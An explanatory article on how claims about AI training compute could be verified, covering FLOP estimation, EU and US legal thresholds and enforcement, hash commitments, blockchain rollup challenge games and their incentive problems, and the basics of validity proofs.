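# Challenge-based and validity-proof verification of AI training-compute and training-run claims

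## What do developers claim about a training run, and who checks it?

Training a large AI model takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips, and most of what outsiders know about a training run comes from the company that ran it. Governments have begun to attach legal duties to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Verifying training claims means trying to check this number, and other statements about the run, without taking the developer's word for it. The prover, usually the developer or its state, makes the claim, and the verifier, which may be a regulator, an auditor or another state, checks it.

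A verifier could in principle repeat the whole run, but that would take a second cluster of the same size, the same weeks of work, and a copy of the developer's code and data. Blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers maintain together, have a smaller version of this problem. Their engineers address it with rollups, which execute transactions outside a main blockchain and post the results to it. Rollups use two methods to check those results.

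Under challenge-based verification, also called optimistic verification, the verifier accepts a claim unless someone disputes it within a set time. Its safety depends on at least one party being able to check the claim and willing to dispute it.

With a validity proof, the prover supplies the result and a short cryptographic proof that it was computed correctly. The verifier needs no challenger and can check the proof with far less computation than repeating the original work would take.

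Whether either method carries over to AI depends first on what the developer is claiming.

### Four kinds of claim

A training run is a long chain of nearly identical training steps. In each step the model makes predictions on one batch of data (the forward pass), the software works out how each of the model's weights contributed to the errors (the backward pass), and a program called the optimizer adjusts the weights. Every so often the developer saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and of the optimizer's internal state at that step, so that the run can resume from there after a failure. The checkpoints, together with the data, code, settings and random seeds, make up the training record. A developer can use that record to support four different claims:

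- the run used at most X operations;
- the run used at least X operations;
- the run followed an agreed procedure, or used an agreed dataset;
- this particular model came from this run.

Regulators mostly care about the upper bound. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, gives "fewer than X operations" as an example of a rule that states might want to verify. The upper bound is also the hardest claim to support from a record, because a perfect record of a small run does not rule out a second run that nobody recorded.

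A lower bound is easier to verify. Each step the verifier confirms adds a known number of operations, and the claim is established once the confirmed steps add up to X, whatever else the developer ran. A customer who pays another firm to train a model would want this kind of claim. So would a verifier trying to account for all of a country's chips, because the developer then has a reason to exaggerate, since any operations it can attribute to a declared run need no other explanation.

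A developer can claim to have followed rules about procedure and data, such as "no training on this category of material". *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) lists the compute consumed, the training regime and the data filters among the things a verification system should be able to establish.

The other claims about a training run are of little use without a link between the run and the model. A developer could present a genuine, fully checkable record of a modest run and then release a model that came from a much larger one. Baker and colleagues therefore treat verifying that trained models "were generated as claimed" as a goal of its own, separate from the problem of undeclared compute.

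### Two ways to count operations

Developers estimate the number of operations in a large training run rather than counting them one by one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe the two usual methods.

One works from the model's architecture. For large language models of the ordinary "dense" kind, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token (a word or piece of a word), the estimate is

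C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six has a simple origin. In the forward pass each parameter costs about one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass costs about twice as much, because it has to compute the effect of the error on both the weights and the values passing between layers. Two plus four is six. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and saw 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

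The formula omits the computation that grows with the length of the input, which is negligible only when the model is large compared with that length. For mixture-of-experts models, P should count only the parameters used for each token. Kimi K2 has roughly a trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion per token, so using the total would inflate the estimate about thirtyfold.

The other method works from the hardware:

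C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the utilization, the fraction of peak speed that the run achieved. In one of the Commission's worked examples, a language model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100. At a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second and an assumed utilization of 50%, that comes to about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

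The same arithmetic can be used to cross-check the compute for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,384 H100s. That cluster needs about 54 days to perform 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations at 50% utilization, and about 68 days at 40%. A verifier who knew only the chips and the dates could estimate the compute only within a wide range, because narrowing it requires U, which comes from the developer. No cluster can exceed N × L × H, so the verifier can still set an upper limit of about 7.6 × 10²⁵ operations for 54 days on those chips at that peak speed. The peak speed depends on precision, since an H100 performs roughly twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, and the Commission wants all operations counted equally whatever their precision.

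### What the laws count

The best-known compute threshold is in Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act. A "general-purpose" model, meaning one that can competently do a wide range of tasks, is subject to extra duties if it poses "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities when the cumulative compute used to train it exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 51* page still lists that figure in its consolidated text as of 27 July 2026. Llama 3.1 405B's training compute was almost four times the threshold. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, and it can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. The Commission also treats training compute above 10²³ FLOP, together with the ability to generate language, images or video, as an indication that a model is general-purpose.

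As a general rule, a provider's cumulative total should include all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. If a provider generates 100 private synthetic samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. If it merges several models, it must add up the compute used to train each one. It may leave out evaluations and safety testing, failed experiments that contributed only to the staff's knowledge, the training of reward models, and the training of a larger parent model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one. It may also leave out the recomputation of intermediate values to save memory, which can add an extra forward pass to every training step.

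Whether compute counts under the law depends on what the developer used it for. An hour on a cluster counts if the developer spent it making private training data but not testing the finished model, even though a meter on the chips would record much the same activity in both cases. Any technical check of a compute claim will therefore have to establish the purpose of the operations as well as their number.

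The precision requirement is also loose. Providers may use any estimation method, provided they document their assumptions and the estimate is, "in the providers' best judgement", accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. That margin is reasonable for an estimate that may precede the end of training, but a developer could report 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith when the true figure is 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold.

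In the United States, Executive Order 14110 used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations until it was revoked in 2025, and the states have since adopted the same number. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The definition doesn't include a formula or a margin of error. Llama 3.1 405B is well inside the European category, but its training used less than half the operations in the Californian threshold.

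New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10²⁶ threshold. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), it takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its heaviest duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and does not list compute measurement among them.

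### Who checks the number

In California, hardly anyone checks what developers claim about a training run. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a transparency report for each new frontier model. The report must give the release date, supported languages, intended uses and several other items, but not training compute. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Each company works out for itself whether its training compute has passed 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for being a frontier developer. The Attorney General can seek civil penalties for violations, and the law protects certain employees who report them. Such reports may be the most likely way for a false compute figure to come to light.

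New York will have somewhat more in the way of oversight bodies. A new office within the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law, and Chip Dispatch reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reported the office's first full-time hire in late September. On 17 November the state's Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Bot Mutiny lists developers' duties as registration, a published safety framework, transparency reports and incident reports within 72 hours. As in California, nobody outside the company is responsible for measuring the training run.

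The European Union requires much more. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* notes that this duty can arise while a run is still being planned, because developers allocate the compute in advance. Providers must also keep technical documentation. Under the text of the Act published by the Future of Life Institute, this includes the number of operations, the training time, where the data came from, and how the developer curated it.

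Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had formal powers to check developers' claims. Under the European Union's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024), it can request the provider's documentation and anything else it needs to assess compliance. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, can evaluate the model. Its means include independent experts and access to source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), this access may extend to the model's weights, its hosting infrastructure, and everything the provider's own employees can reach. Fines run up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

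It is still unclear how forcefully the Commission will use these powers. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" the first tool of choice, with the formal powers in reserve. But Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. The office is also small. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 people, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

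Even with enough staff, an inspector could not fully check a compute claim using these powers. An inspector who has the weights can count the parameters (P), but the weights don't reveal the number of training tokens (D), the chip-hours or the utilization. For those, the inspector has to rely on the developer's own logs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues wrote in June 2026, before the Commission's powers took effect, that enforcement rests on self-reporting because no technical means of verifying training exists. The powers have not changed this. An inspector can now compel a developer to hand over its account of the run, but can punish a false account only after someone has shown it to be false.

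Self-reporting may be tolerable for domestic law. Tax authorities rely on it too, and large companies have staff who may expose false reports. It is much harder to accept between rival states, and Baker and colleagues argue that governments may refuse to limit their own AI development if they can't tell whether others are doing the same. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point to precedents in arms control. Nuclear safeguards include accounting for material and on-site inspection. The chemical weapons regime has declarations and routine inspections, and states can also demand a challenge inspection, though none ever has. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no verification regime.

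### Fixing the record before anyone asks

If the evidence has to come from the developer, a verifier can at least insist that the developer settle on it early. The tool for this is the hash, a function that turns a file of any size into a short string, typically 32 bytes. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different string, and for a good hash function nobody knows how to find two files with the same one. A developer who publishes the hash of a dataset has therefore made a commitment: the hash does not disclose the data, but if the developer later produces a different dataset, anyone can compute its hash and see the mismatch. (Where outsiders could guess the contents, the developer mixes in a secret random number first, so that nobody can test the guesses.)

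A Merkle tree lets a verifier check one piece of a huge file, whereas checking a single hash of the file takes the entire file. The developer splits the data into pieces and hashes each one, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until one hash is left. That last hash is the Merkle root, and it commits to every piece. To show that a piece belongs to the root, the developer reveals the piece and the one neighbouring hash at each level, and the verifier recomputes the hashes up to the root. With a million pieces there are about 20 levels, so the evidence is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, and the other pieces stay private.

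This saves a great deal of storage in training. The weights of a 405-billion-parameter model occupy about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. If each batch holds 16 million tokens, a run of 15.6 trillion tokens has about 975,000 steps. Keeping the weights after every step would take nearly 800 petabytes, while keeping a 32-byte root for every step takes about 31 megabytes. Developers can store full checkpoints at intervals, or for a recent window of steps, and the roots still commit them to the states they don't store.

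Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues build their design on commitments of this kind. Before training starts, the developer publishes

h = H( H(architecture) ‖ root(dataset) ‖ root(initial weights) )

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining strings end to end. During training, the developer computes roots of selected intermediate results at every step and publishes them in a chain, in which each entry depends on the one before. An auditor signs the end of the chain, and only after that does anyone learn which steps the developer will have to justify.

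Much of the value of these commitments comes from making them during the run. Someone who writes a log afterwards already knows which model came out, what the law's threshold is and often what the auditor wants to see. They can omit a stretch of steps, substitute an acceptable dataset for the real one, or invent a history that ends at the right weights. A developer who had to lodge a commitment with an outside party every few minutes for 54 days did not know these things at the time and cannot revise the commitments later. The outside party is essential because a hash kept only on the developer's own disk could have been created at any time.

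These commitments help most with two of the four claims. If the dataset's root was public before the first step, the developer can't later swap the dataset. And if the hash of a released model matches the last root in the chain, the model is tied to that record. The commitments help very little with the upper bound, because the chain covers only the run the developer chose to commit to.

A commitment does not guarantee that its contents are true, because a developer can commit, on time and consistently, to a computation that never took place. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call these phantom computations and conclude that they are possible in a system where the trainer produces all the commitments. They propose adding a network tap that the developer does not control. The tap would copy or hash the traffic between machines in the data center, and the developer's account of each step would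 have to match the tap's output.

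## How does a blockchain rollup settle a challenged claim?

The operator of a rollup can publish a commitment to a computation that never took place, just as an AI developer can. Optimistic rollups deal with this by leaving every claim open to dispute for about a week. Anyone who repeats the computation and gets a different answer can object, and the main chain then determines whether the claim is valid. Computing on the main chain is slow and expensive, so the method needs a way to settle a dispute about a trillion instructions by running only one of them there.

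### What a rollup posts

A rollup posts its users' transactions to its main chain, usually Ethereum, in compressed batches, along with a claim about the result of executing them. The rollup's state includes every account balance and everything its programs have stored. The operator arranges this state as a Merkle tree and posts only the Merkle root.

Anyone with the previous state and the latest batch can execute the transactions and compute the new root. Ethereum records the root without checking it this way, because every computer in its network would have to repeat the work.

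Users bring money onto a rollup by locking it in a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain) on Ethereum. The contract pays out withdrawals according to the latest accepted root, so a thief could gain a lot by getting a false root accepted. The three leading optimistic rollups, Arbitrum, Base and Optimism, held over $30 billion in February 2025, according to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (Berger, Felten and colleagues, 2025).

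### From claim to penalty

The proposer, the party that posts a root, must lock up a bond with it. On Optimism's main rollup the bond is 0.08 ETH (ether, Ethereum's currency), according to *OP Mainnet*, a page on the rollup-monitoring site L2BEAT. Arbitrum requires at least 3,600 ETH, which *One Node, Two Roles* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) values at about $9.8 million.

Posting the root opens the challenge window. If nobody objects before it closes, the contract treats the root as correct. To object, a challenger posts a bond and a competing claim, and the two sides then have to find exactly where they disagree.

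The proposer and the challenger both executed the same transactions, from the same starting state, on the same simulated processor, so each can produce a hash of the processor's complete state after any number of instructions. Suppose the computation took 2⁴⁰ instructions, or about 1.1 trillion, and the proposer's version first goes wrong at instruction 700 billion. The two sides agree on the starting hash but not on the final one.

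They first compare hashes at the halfway point, around instruction 550 billion. The hashes match, so the error lies in the second half. At the next midpoint, around 825 billion, the hashes differ, so the error lies between 550 and 825 billion. They match again at around 687 billion, which narrows the range to between 687 and 825 billion. Each round halves the disputed range. After 10 rounds about a billion instructions remain, after 20 about a million, after 30 exactly 1,024, and after 40 just one. Both sides always agree on the state at the start of the range and disagree on the state at the end, so the search must finish at a single instruction where they agree on the state before it but not after it. A computation a thousand times longer would need only ten more rounds.

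The referee, which until now has only stored hashes and kept time, executes that one instruction. The processor's full state may run to gigabytes, but a single instruction reads and writes only a few bytes, so one of the parties supplies those bytes and the neighbouring hashes that show they belong to the agreed state. The referee checks the hashes, runs the instruction, computes the new state's root hash and compares it with what each side claimed.

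The loser forfeits its bond, and some or all of it goes to the winner. Each side has limited time to respond, and a party that runs out of time also loses.

On OP Mainnet, a dispute can go through 73 levels. Base's *Fault Dispute Game* specifies that the players first search over the rollup's successive roots until they reach one disputed block of transactions, and then over the instructions that processed the block. Each side starts with three and a half days on its clock. The bond rises by about 9.5% with every level, from 0.08 ETH to roughly 60 ETH for the last move, and the bonds along one full path total 691 ETH. Any claim is therefore cheap to post but expensive to defend to the end, though the defender of a correct claim gets the money back.

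### From one honest server to one honest challenger

The method is older than rollups. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) describes a client with a weak computer who rents computing power from several cloud servers and trusts none of them. If the servers return different answers, the client can referee between them and is guaranteed to find the correct answer if at least one server is honest. A majority vote gives a much weaker guarantee, since two dishonest servers out of three would win it. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the computation's length, and the protocol needs no cryptography beyond a good hash function. The researchers also built Quin, a prototype for ordinary Windows programs, and ran it on live cloud servers.

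The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), gave the approach its name. It also added a single-round protocol for a narrower class of computations.

A rollup replaces the client with a smart contract and lets anyone act as a server. Kalodner, Felten and colleagues described Arbitrum's challenge protocol in 2018. Open participation lets an attacker enter the same dispute many times under different names, a problem the cloud client did not have. In Arbitrum's original protocol, whoever defended the correct claim had to face opponents one at a time, so an attacker willing to lose many bonds could delay the claim for a long time.

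BoLD, the protocol that replaced it, pits all the claims against each other at once. Because the computation is deterministic, there is only one correct sequence of hashes, and anyone can post a bond on it and defend it. According to Arbitrum's *BoLD*, a single honest party that does so will always win. Arbitrum launched BoLD on its main rollup, Arbitrum One, on 12 February 2025. The challenge window is 6.4 days, according to Arbitrum's glossary, and a dispute adds at most one more window of the same length. Berger and colleagues estimate that an honest party may need to send up to about 60 transactions to win.

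### What the guarantee depends on

A challenger cannot re-execute transactions it has never seen, so all the data has to be public. If the operator could withhold a batch, it could post any root it liked, and nobody could show which instruction was wrong. OP Mainnet publishes all the data on Ethereum, in cheap temporary storage that lasts long enough to cover a dispute.

Execution also has to be deterministic. If two honest parties could run the same program on the same data and get slightly different results, they would post different roots, and the halving procedure would dutifully lead them to an instruction where they differ. The referee would then punish one of them for nothing. Rollups avoid this by defining a simulated processor whose every instruction has exactly one correct result. (Neural-network training on ordinary chips often fails this condition, which is the main obstacle to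 disputing a training run in the same way.)

At least one honest party must be able to afford to challenge false claims. Anchuri and colleagues estimate that running an Arbitrum node costs about $1 an hour, but the bond costs far more. At an interest rate of 5% a year, locking up $9.8 million costs about $56 an hour, or close to half a million dollars a year. Challengers can pool their money, but they need enough to answer every false claim, and they need it ready before the dispute.

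Finally, the challenger's moves have to reach the main chain in time. An attacker who could keep them out of Ethereum's blocks until the challenger's clock ran out would win. The challenge window is a week long to leave time for a response to such an attack. The Ethereum community widely expects that it could move to a new version of the chain within seven days if someone acquired enough of Ethereum's stake to decide which blocks the network accepts.

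Bribery is a cheaper way to censor. A different participant proposes each Ethereum block and chooses which transactions go in it, so an attacker could pay each of them to leave the challenger's move out. Berger and colleagues treat this as a bidding game. The window contains T blocks, and the defender of the correct claim has a budget D and must get N transactions into them, at most one per block. The defender can offer D/N in every block until it has won N times. The attacker can afford to let N − 1 of these through, but must match the offer in all the others. It therefore needs a budget A of at least

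A = D × (T − N + 1) / N

For BoLD, T is about 50,000 and N is about 60, so the attacker has to spend roughly 832 times as much as the defender has. An attacker willing to spend $10 billion, roughly the amount it could have stolen from Arbitrum, would fail against a defender with $12 million. About 2% of block proposers use Ethereum's default software, which ranks transactions by fee, so an attacker would have to fill one of these proposers' whole blocks to keep a single transaction out. Accounting for these proposers reduces the amount the defender needs to $5.6 million. A proposed change to Ethereum would let about 20 participants each get a transaction included, which would reduce that amount to less than $1 million.

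Under the same formula, shortening the window to one day (7,200 blocks) lowers the ratio to 119, and the defender would need $84 million. A protocol that takes fewer moves is safer because its ratio is higher.

A large company can afford these sums, but most users can't. Although anyone is permitted to challenge a claim, in practice the guarantee depends on a fairly small number of well-funded parties who have a reason to monitor claims.

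### The verifier's dilemma

A validator re-executes a rollup and disputes any false claims, but earns a reward only when someone cheats. If the threat of a challenge deters all cheating, the validator earns nothing. Luu and colleagues called this problem the verifier's dilemma in 2015.

Arbitrum's figures show how bad the deal is. It posts one claim an hour, and a validator spends about $57 an hour on the node and the locked bond. If a fraction q of claims are false and a successful challenge pays R, the expected profit per claim is

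q × R − $57

*Hollow Victory* (Lee, 2025) reports that Arbitrum's documentation guarantees the winner only 1% of the proposer's confiscated $9.8 million bond, although the rollup's governing body can award more. At 1%, the validator needs a fraud every 72 days to break even, assuming it is always the first to challenge. If it received the entire bond, it would break even with one false claim in about 172,000, or one fraud every 20 years at one claim an hour. If nobody ever cheats, it loses about $500,000 a year.

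*Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (Landis, 2023) models the decisions to cheat and to check as a game between one proposer and one validator. In its example, the proposer stakes an amount s, and a successful fraud brings in 24s. Checking costs the validator s/24, and catching a fraud earns it s/2. The proposer will be honest if it expects a check, but a validator that expects honesty will skip the check to save money. Once the proposer expects no check, it will cheat, which makes checking profitable again. Full honesty with full checking is therefore not a stable outcome.

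In the stable outcome, both sides act partly at random. The validator is indifferent to checking when the expected reward, the probability of fraud times s/2, equals the cost of s/24, so the proposer cheats on one claim in 12. The proposer is indifferent to cheating when the expected gain, the chance of escaping a check times 24s, equals the expected loss, the chance of being caught times s, so the validator skips one check in 25. One claim in 300 would then be a fraud that succeeds. (Landis's solution has the proposer honest about 70% of the time, but it only sets the validator's average payoff to zero, and a validator facing that much fraud would do better to check every claim.) The rate of cheating in this calculation depends on the cost of checking and the reward for catching fraud. The size of the potential theft affects only how often the validator has to check.

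Real rollups are probably safer than those in the model, because people also check for reasons it leaves out. Heavy users have their own money on the rollup, businesses that build on it need to run a node anyway for the data, and the company behind it has a great deal to lose from a successful fraud. That is a decent argument for trusting Arbitrum, but it depends on who happens to be checking, and the protocol doesn't ensure that they will continue.

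### Paying people to check

Landis finds problems with most of the remedies she discusses. The main chain could check claims at random, but when a fraud is worth 24 times the stake, it would have to check more than 96% of claims to deter a rational proposer. The operator could plant deliberate errors for validators to find, but someone would have to pay for the forfeited bonds, and validators might learn to check only the nodes that plant errors. Hidden rewards that a validator can find only by doing the work would solve the problem in her model, if anyone could design them.

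An attention test is similar to this but uses a penalty. *Looking for Attention* (Lee, 2025) proposes that the contract occasionally pick a validator at random and demand, by a deadline, the two hashes directly beneath the latest root in the Merkle tree. A validator who hasn't computed the state won't know the hashes, so it misses the deadline and pays a fine. Staying attentive is worthwhile if its cost per claim is no more than the fine multiplied by the validator's chance of being tested.

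Lee assumes that a node costs $600 a month and that the rollup posts a claim every ten minutes, so staying attentive costs a validator about 14 cents per claim. With ten validators and a fine of $498, the contract needs to test a validator on only 0.28% of claims, or one claim every two or three days. Each validator would be tested about once every 25 days.

The weakness is that the correct answer is the same for everybody. A lazy validator can ask a diligent one for the two hashes, and one person can register as ten validators and answer for all of them from a single machine. Anchuri and colleagues study this problem in schemes that reward attention instead of fining its absence. Let c be the hourly cost of running a node and d the hourly cost of registering one more identity on a node that already exists. If the total reward does not shrink as more identities join, then the number of independent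 operators who will each keep to a single identity is at most

1 + 2d/c

When d is small, someone who already runs a node can collect another share of the reward more cheaply than a newcomer can, so the reward pays for extra identities without adding any checking. One design requires each identity to produce its own cryptographic proof for every block. At the default settings on Arbitrum, this costs $0.91 an hour per identity, compared with $1 for the node, so the limit is two independent operators.

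Making each proof cover 16 times as many intermediate values from the execution raises the limit to 29 operators, but it requires every operator to do a lot of extra work, added to make proofs expensive to produce. A reward that falls once enough identities have joined can support 30 operators without this extra work. However, the same kind of reward can also result in 15 operators with two identities each, and the analysis assumes that operators do not collude. Even when these schemes work, they pay only for re-execution, so someone still has to put up the bond and fight the dispute.

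A larger prize for winning a dispute also lets a cheating proposer recover more of its own bond. In *Hollow Victory*, Lee describes a proposer who posts a false root and, when an honest validator objects, uses a second account to win the challenge. If winners receive the whole bond, the failed fraud costs almost nothing. OP Mainnet does give winners the entire losing stake, and L2BEAT notes that accounts under common control could play against each other for free. Arbitrum's 1% guarantee largely prevents this but offers honest challengers very little.

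*(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols* (Lee, Nguyen and Lee, 2025) shows that the trade-off is hard to avoid when only one challenger can win. If challengers can pay to go first, competition for the slot uses up the prize, and honest challengers lose money on average. If the order is fair, each challenger's chance of winning falls as more take part, so the prize must grow with their number. But if every valid challenge shares the reward and the protocol destroys part of the bond, honest challengers can cover their costs while the cheater still takes a real loss.

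This standard is strict because it requires every honest challenger to break even, while a rollup needs only one. The model also compresses the dispute into a single stage. But BoLD still recognises a single winner, so the finding applies to the largest bond in use.

### Optimistic rollups in late 2026

Nobody seems to publish a count of real disputes. L2BEAT tracks each rollup's bonds, clocks, outages and upgrades in detail, but not how often anyone has fought a dispute to the end. Landis wrote in 2023 that the verifier's dilemma had not become a practical problem because rollups had not yet decentralised transaction processing. All three large rollups now let anyone with enough money challenge a claim. A lack of disputes would be equally consistent with successful deterrence and with nobody having tried very hard to cheat.

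OP Mainnet still used the interactive game in November 2026. An upgrade on 24 September changed the format of the game's claims but kept the 0.08 ETH bond, the three-and-a-half-day clocks and the 73 levels.

Base abandoned the interactive game in May 2026 because, according to its *Proof System*, withdrawals took at least seven days and an incorrect root could become final if challengers ran out of money to dispute every bad claim. Most claims on Base now come with a signature from a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor that signs what it has computed. A challenger can overturn a false claim with a single validity proof, without any halving. A claim with only one kind of evidence has a waiting period of five days according to L2BEAT's *Base Chain*, though Base's specification gives seven. The waiting period is one day for a claim backed by both a signature and a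 validity proof.

This removes the long exchange of moves, but someone still has to notice the fraud. It also turns the dispute into a race to prove the fraud. Lee, Nguyen and Lee point out that a cheating proposer knows about the false claim before anyone else, so it can prepare a proof against itself in advance and collect the reward first.

On both OP Mainnet and Base, two groups of keyholders can jointly replace the contracts without delay, so users have to trust those groups as well as the dispute protocol. This power offers some protection against a bug in the protocol, but it also means that the largest rollups have not yet run on challenges alone.

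The two remaining large rollups are also moving towards validity proofs. Optimism (2026) announced in February that these proofs would become standard for its software, starting with OP Mainnet, and would eliminate the challenge period. In August, Arbitrum said it had extended BoLD to accept validity proofs. A claim would become final once it had a valid proof and a committee had confirmed the same result, which would cut the wait from days to hours. If no proof arrived, the rollup would use the ordinary challenge window. The company behind Arbitrum still had to put the change to a vote of the rollup's governing body.

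## How can a cryptographic proof replace the challenge?

In a validity rollup, the contract on Ethereum accepts a new root only after checking a proof of it. *Unaligned Incentives* (Chaliasos, Swann and colleagues, 2025) explains that a batch is final once that check succeeds, so nobody waits a week for objections. Because nobody needs to re-execute the transactions, some of these rollups publish only the changes to balances and storage.

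This is possible because checking an answer can take far less work than finding it.

### Checking a product without multiplying

Matrix multiplication makes up most of the work in a neural network. In the 1970s Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a quick check for it. Suppose a prover claims that C = AB, where the rows of each matrix are:

- A: (1, 2) and (3, 4)
- B: (5, 6) and (7, 8)
- C: (19, 22) and (43, 51)

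The last entry of C should be 50. To test the claim, the verifier draws a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr. If r = (1, 1), then Br = (11, 15) and A(Br) = (41, 93), but Cr = (41, 94). The verifier therefore rejects the claim without multiplying A by B.

With r = (1, 0), both sides equal (19, 43) and the check misses the error, because the zero cancels the column containing it. If each entry of r is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the check misses a wrong product at most half the time, and 20 repetitions reduce the chance of a miss to below one in a million. Choosing each entry from p possible values instead reduces that chance to at most 1/p in a single try.

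Multiplying two n × n matrices the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications, and the check takes 3n². For n = 10,000, that is a trillion multiplications compared with 300 million.

The prover must commit to C before learning r. A prover who knew that r would be (1, 1) could submit (44, 49) as the bottom row, which adds up to 93 and passes. The check also needs exact arithmetic, which training on GPUs doesn't use.

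### From a computation to an equation

A validity proof applies the same idea to a whole program. *A Review of zk-SNARKs* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2022) uses the program (s₁ × s₂) × s₃ as an example. For inputs 2, 3 and 4, the prover records the intermediate value, 6, and the output, 24. This record of every value in the computation is called the execution trace.

The next step is to translate the program's rules into constraints, which are equations that the values in the trace must satisfy. Here there are two, one for each multiplication:

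s₁ × s₂ − s₄ = 0 and s₄ × s₃ − s₅ = 0

All the values belong to a finite field, meaning the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, with arithmetic that wraps around at p and involves no rounding.

The prover then merges the constraints into one polynomial. The left-hand inputs of the two multiplications are 2 and 6, and the polynomial 4x − 2 takes those values at x = 1 and x = 2. In the same way, x + 2 gives the right-hand inputs (3 and 4) and 18x − 12 gives the outputs (6 and 24). Multiplying the inputs and subtracting the outputs gives

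P(x) = (4x − 2)(x + 2) − (18x − 12) = 4(x − 1)(x − 2)

Both constraints hold exactly when P is zero at 1 and 2, or equivalently, when (x − 1)(x − 2) divides P. The quotient here is 4. A million constraints would need a million points, but still only one divisibility claim to check.

Now suppose the prover claims that the output is 25. The output polynomial becomes 19x − 13, P becomes 4x² − 13x + 9, and P is no longer divisible by (x − 1)(x − 2). If the prover still offers 4 as the quotient, the verifier can pick a random number z and test whether P(z) = 4(z − 1)(z − 2). That equation is true only for z = 1, so if the field has two billion elements, the false claim has one chance in two billion of passing.

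Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so longer computations need a larger set of possible z. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system for proving the outputs of language models that computes in a field of about 2³¹ elements but draws its random points from an extension of that field with about 2¹²⁴ elements.

The polynomials are as long as the trace, so the prover sends the verifier a polynomial commitment instead. Once z is known, the prover reveals the polynomials' values at z, with short evidence that they come from the committed polynomials. In hash-based systems, the commitment is a Merkle root over the polynomial's values at many points, and the prover opens a random sample of them.

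The prover and verifier don't need to exchange messages either. The prover can compute z by hashing its own commitments, so it can't know z until it has fixed the polynomials. A cheating prover can keep changing the polynomials and trying again, so the chance of success on each try has to be about 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The proof consists of the commitments, the revealed values and the evidence for them.

### Short proofs and secret ones

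Cryptographers ask for four properties from such a system:

- **Completeness:** an honest prover with a true statement can always convince the verifier.
- **Soundness:** a dishonest prover has only a negligible chance of convincing the verifier of a false statement.
- **Succinctness:** the proof is short, and checking it takes much less work than the computation did.
- **Zero knowledge:** the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true.

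A proof can have zero knowledge without being succinct. Chen and colleagues give the example of a prover who has coloured the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match, and who wants to keep the colouring secret. In each round, the prover shuffles the three colours at random and commits to the colour of every point. The verifier picks one connection, and the prover reveals the colours at its two ends. The verifier sees only two different colours, which the shuffle has made meaningless. The exchange is very long because it takes many rounds to catch a faulty colouring reliably. If the network has 100 connections, each round has at least a 1% chance of exposing the fault, and after 1,000 rounds the prover's chance of escaping is about one in 23,000.

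Most rollups need their proofs to be short and sound. People usually call them "ZK rollups", but Chaliasos and colleagues note that "validity rollups" would be more accurate, because they don't have to keep anything private. Their transactions are generally public anyway.

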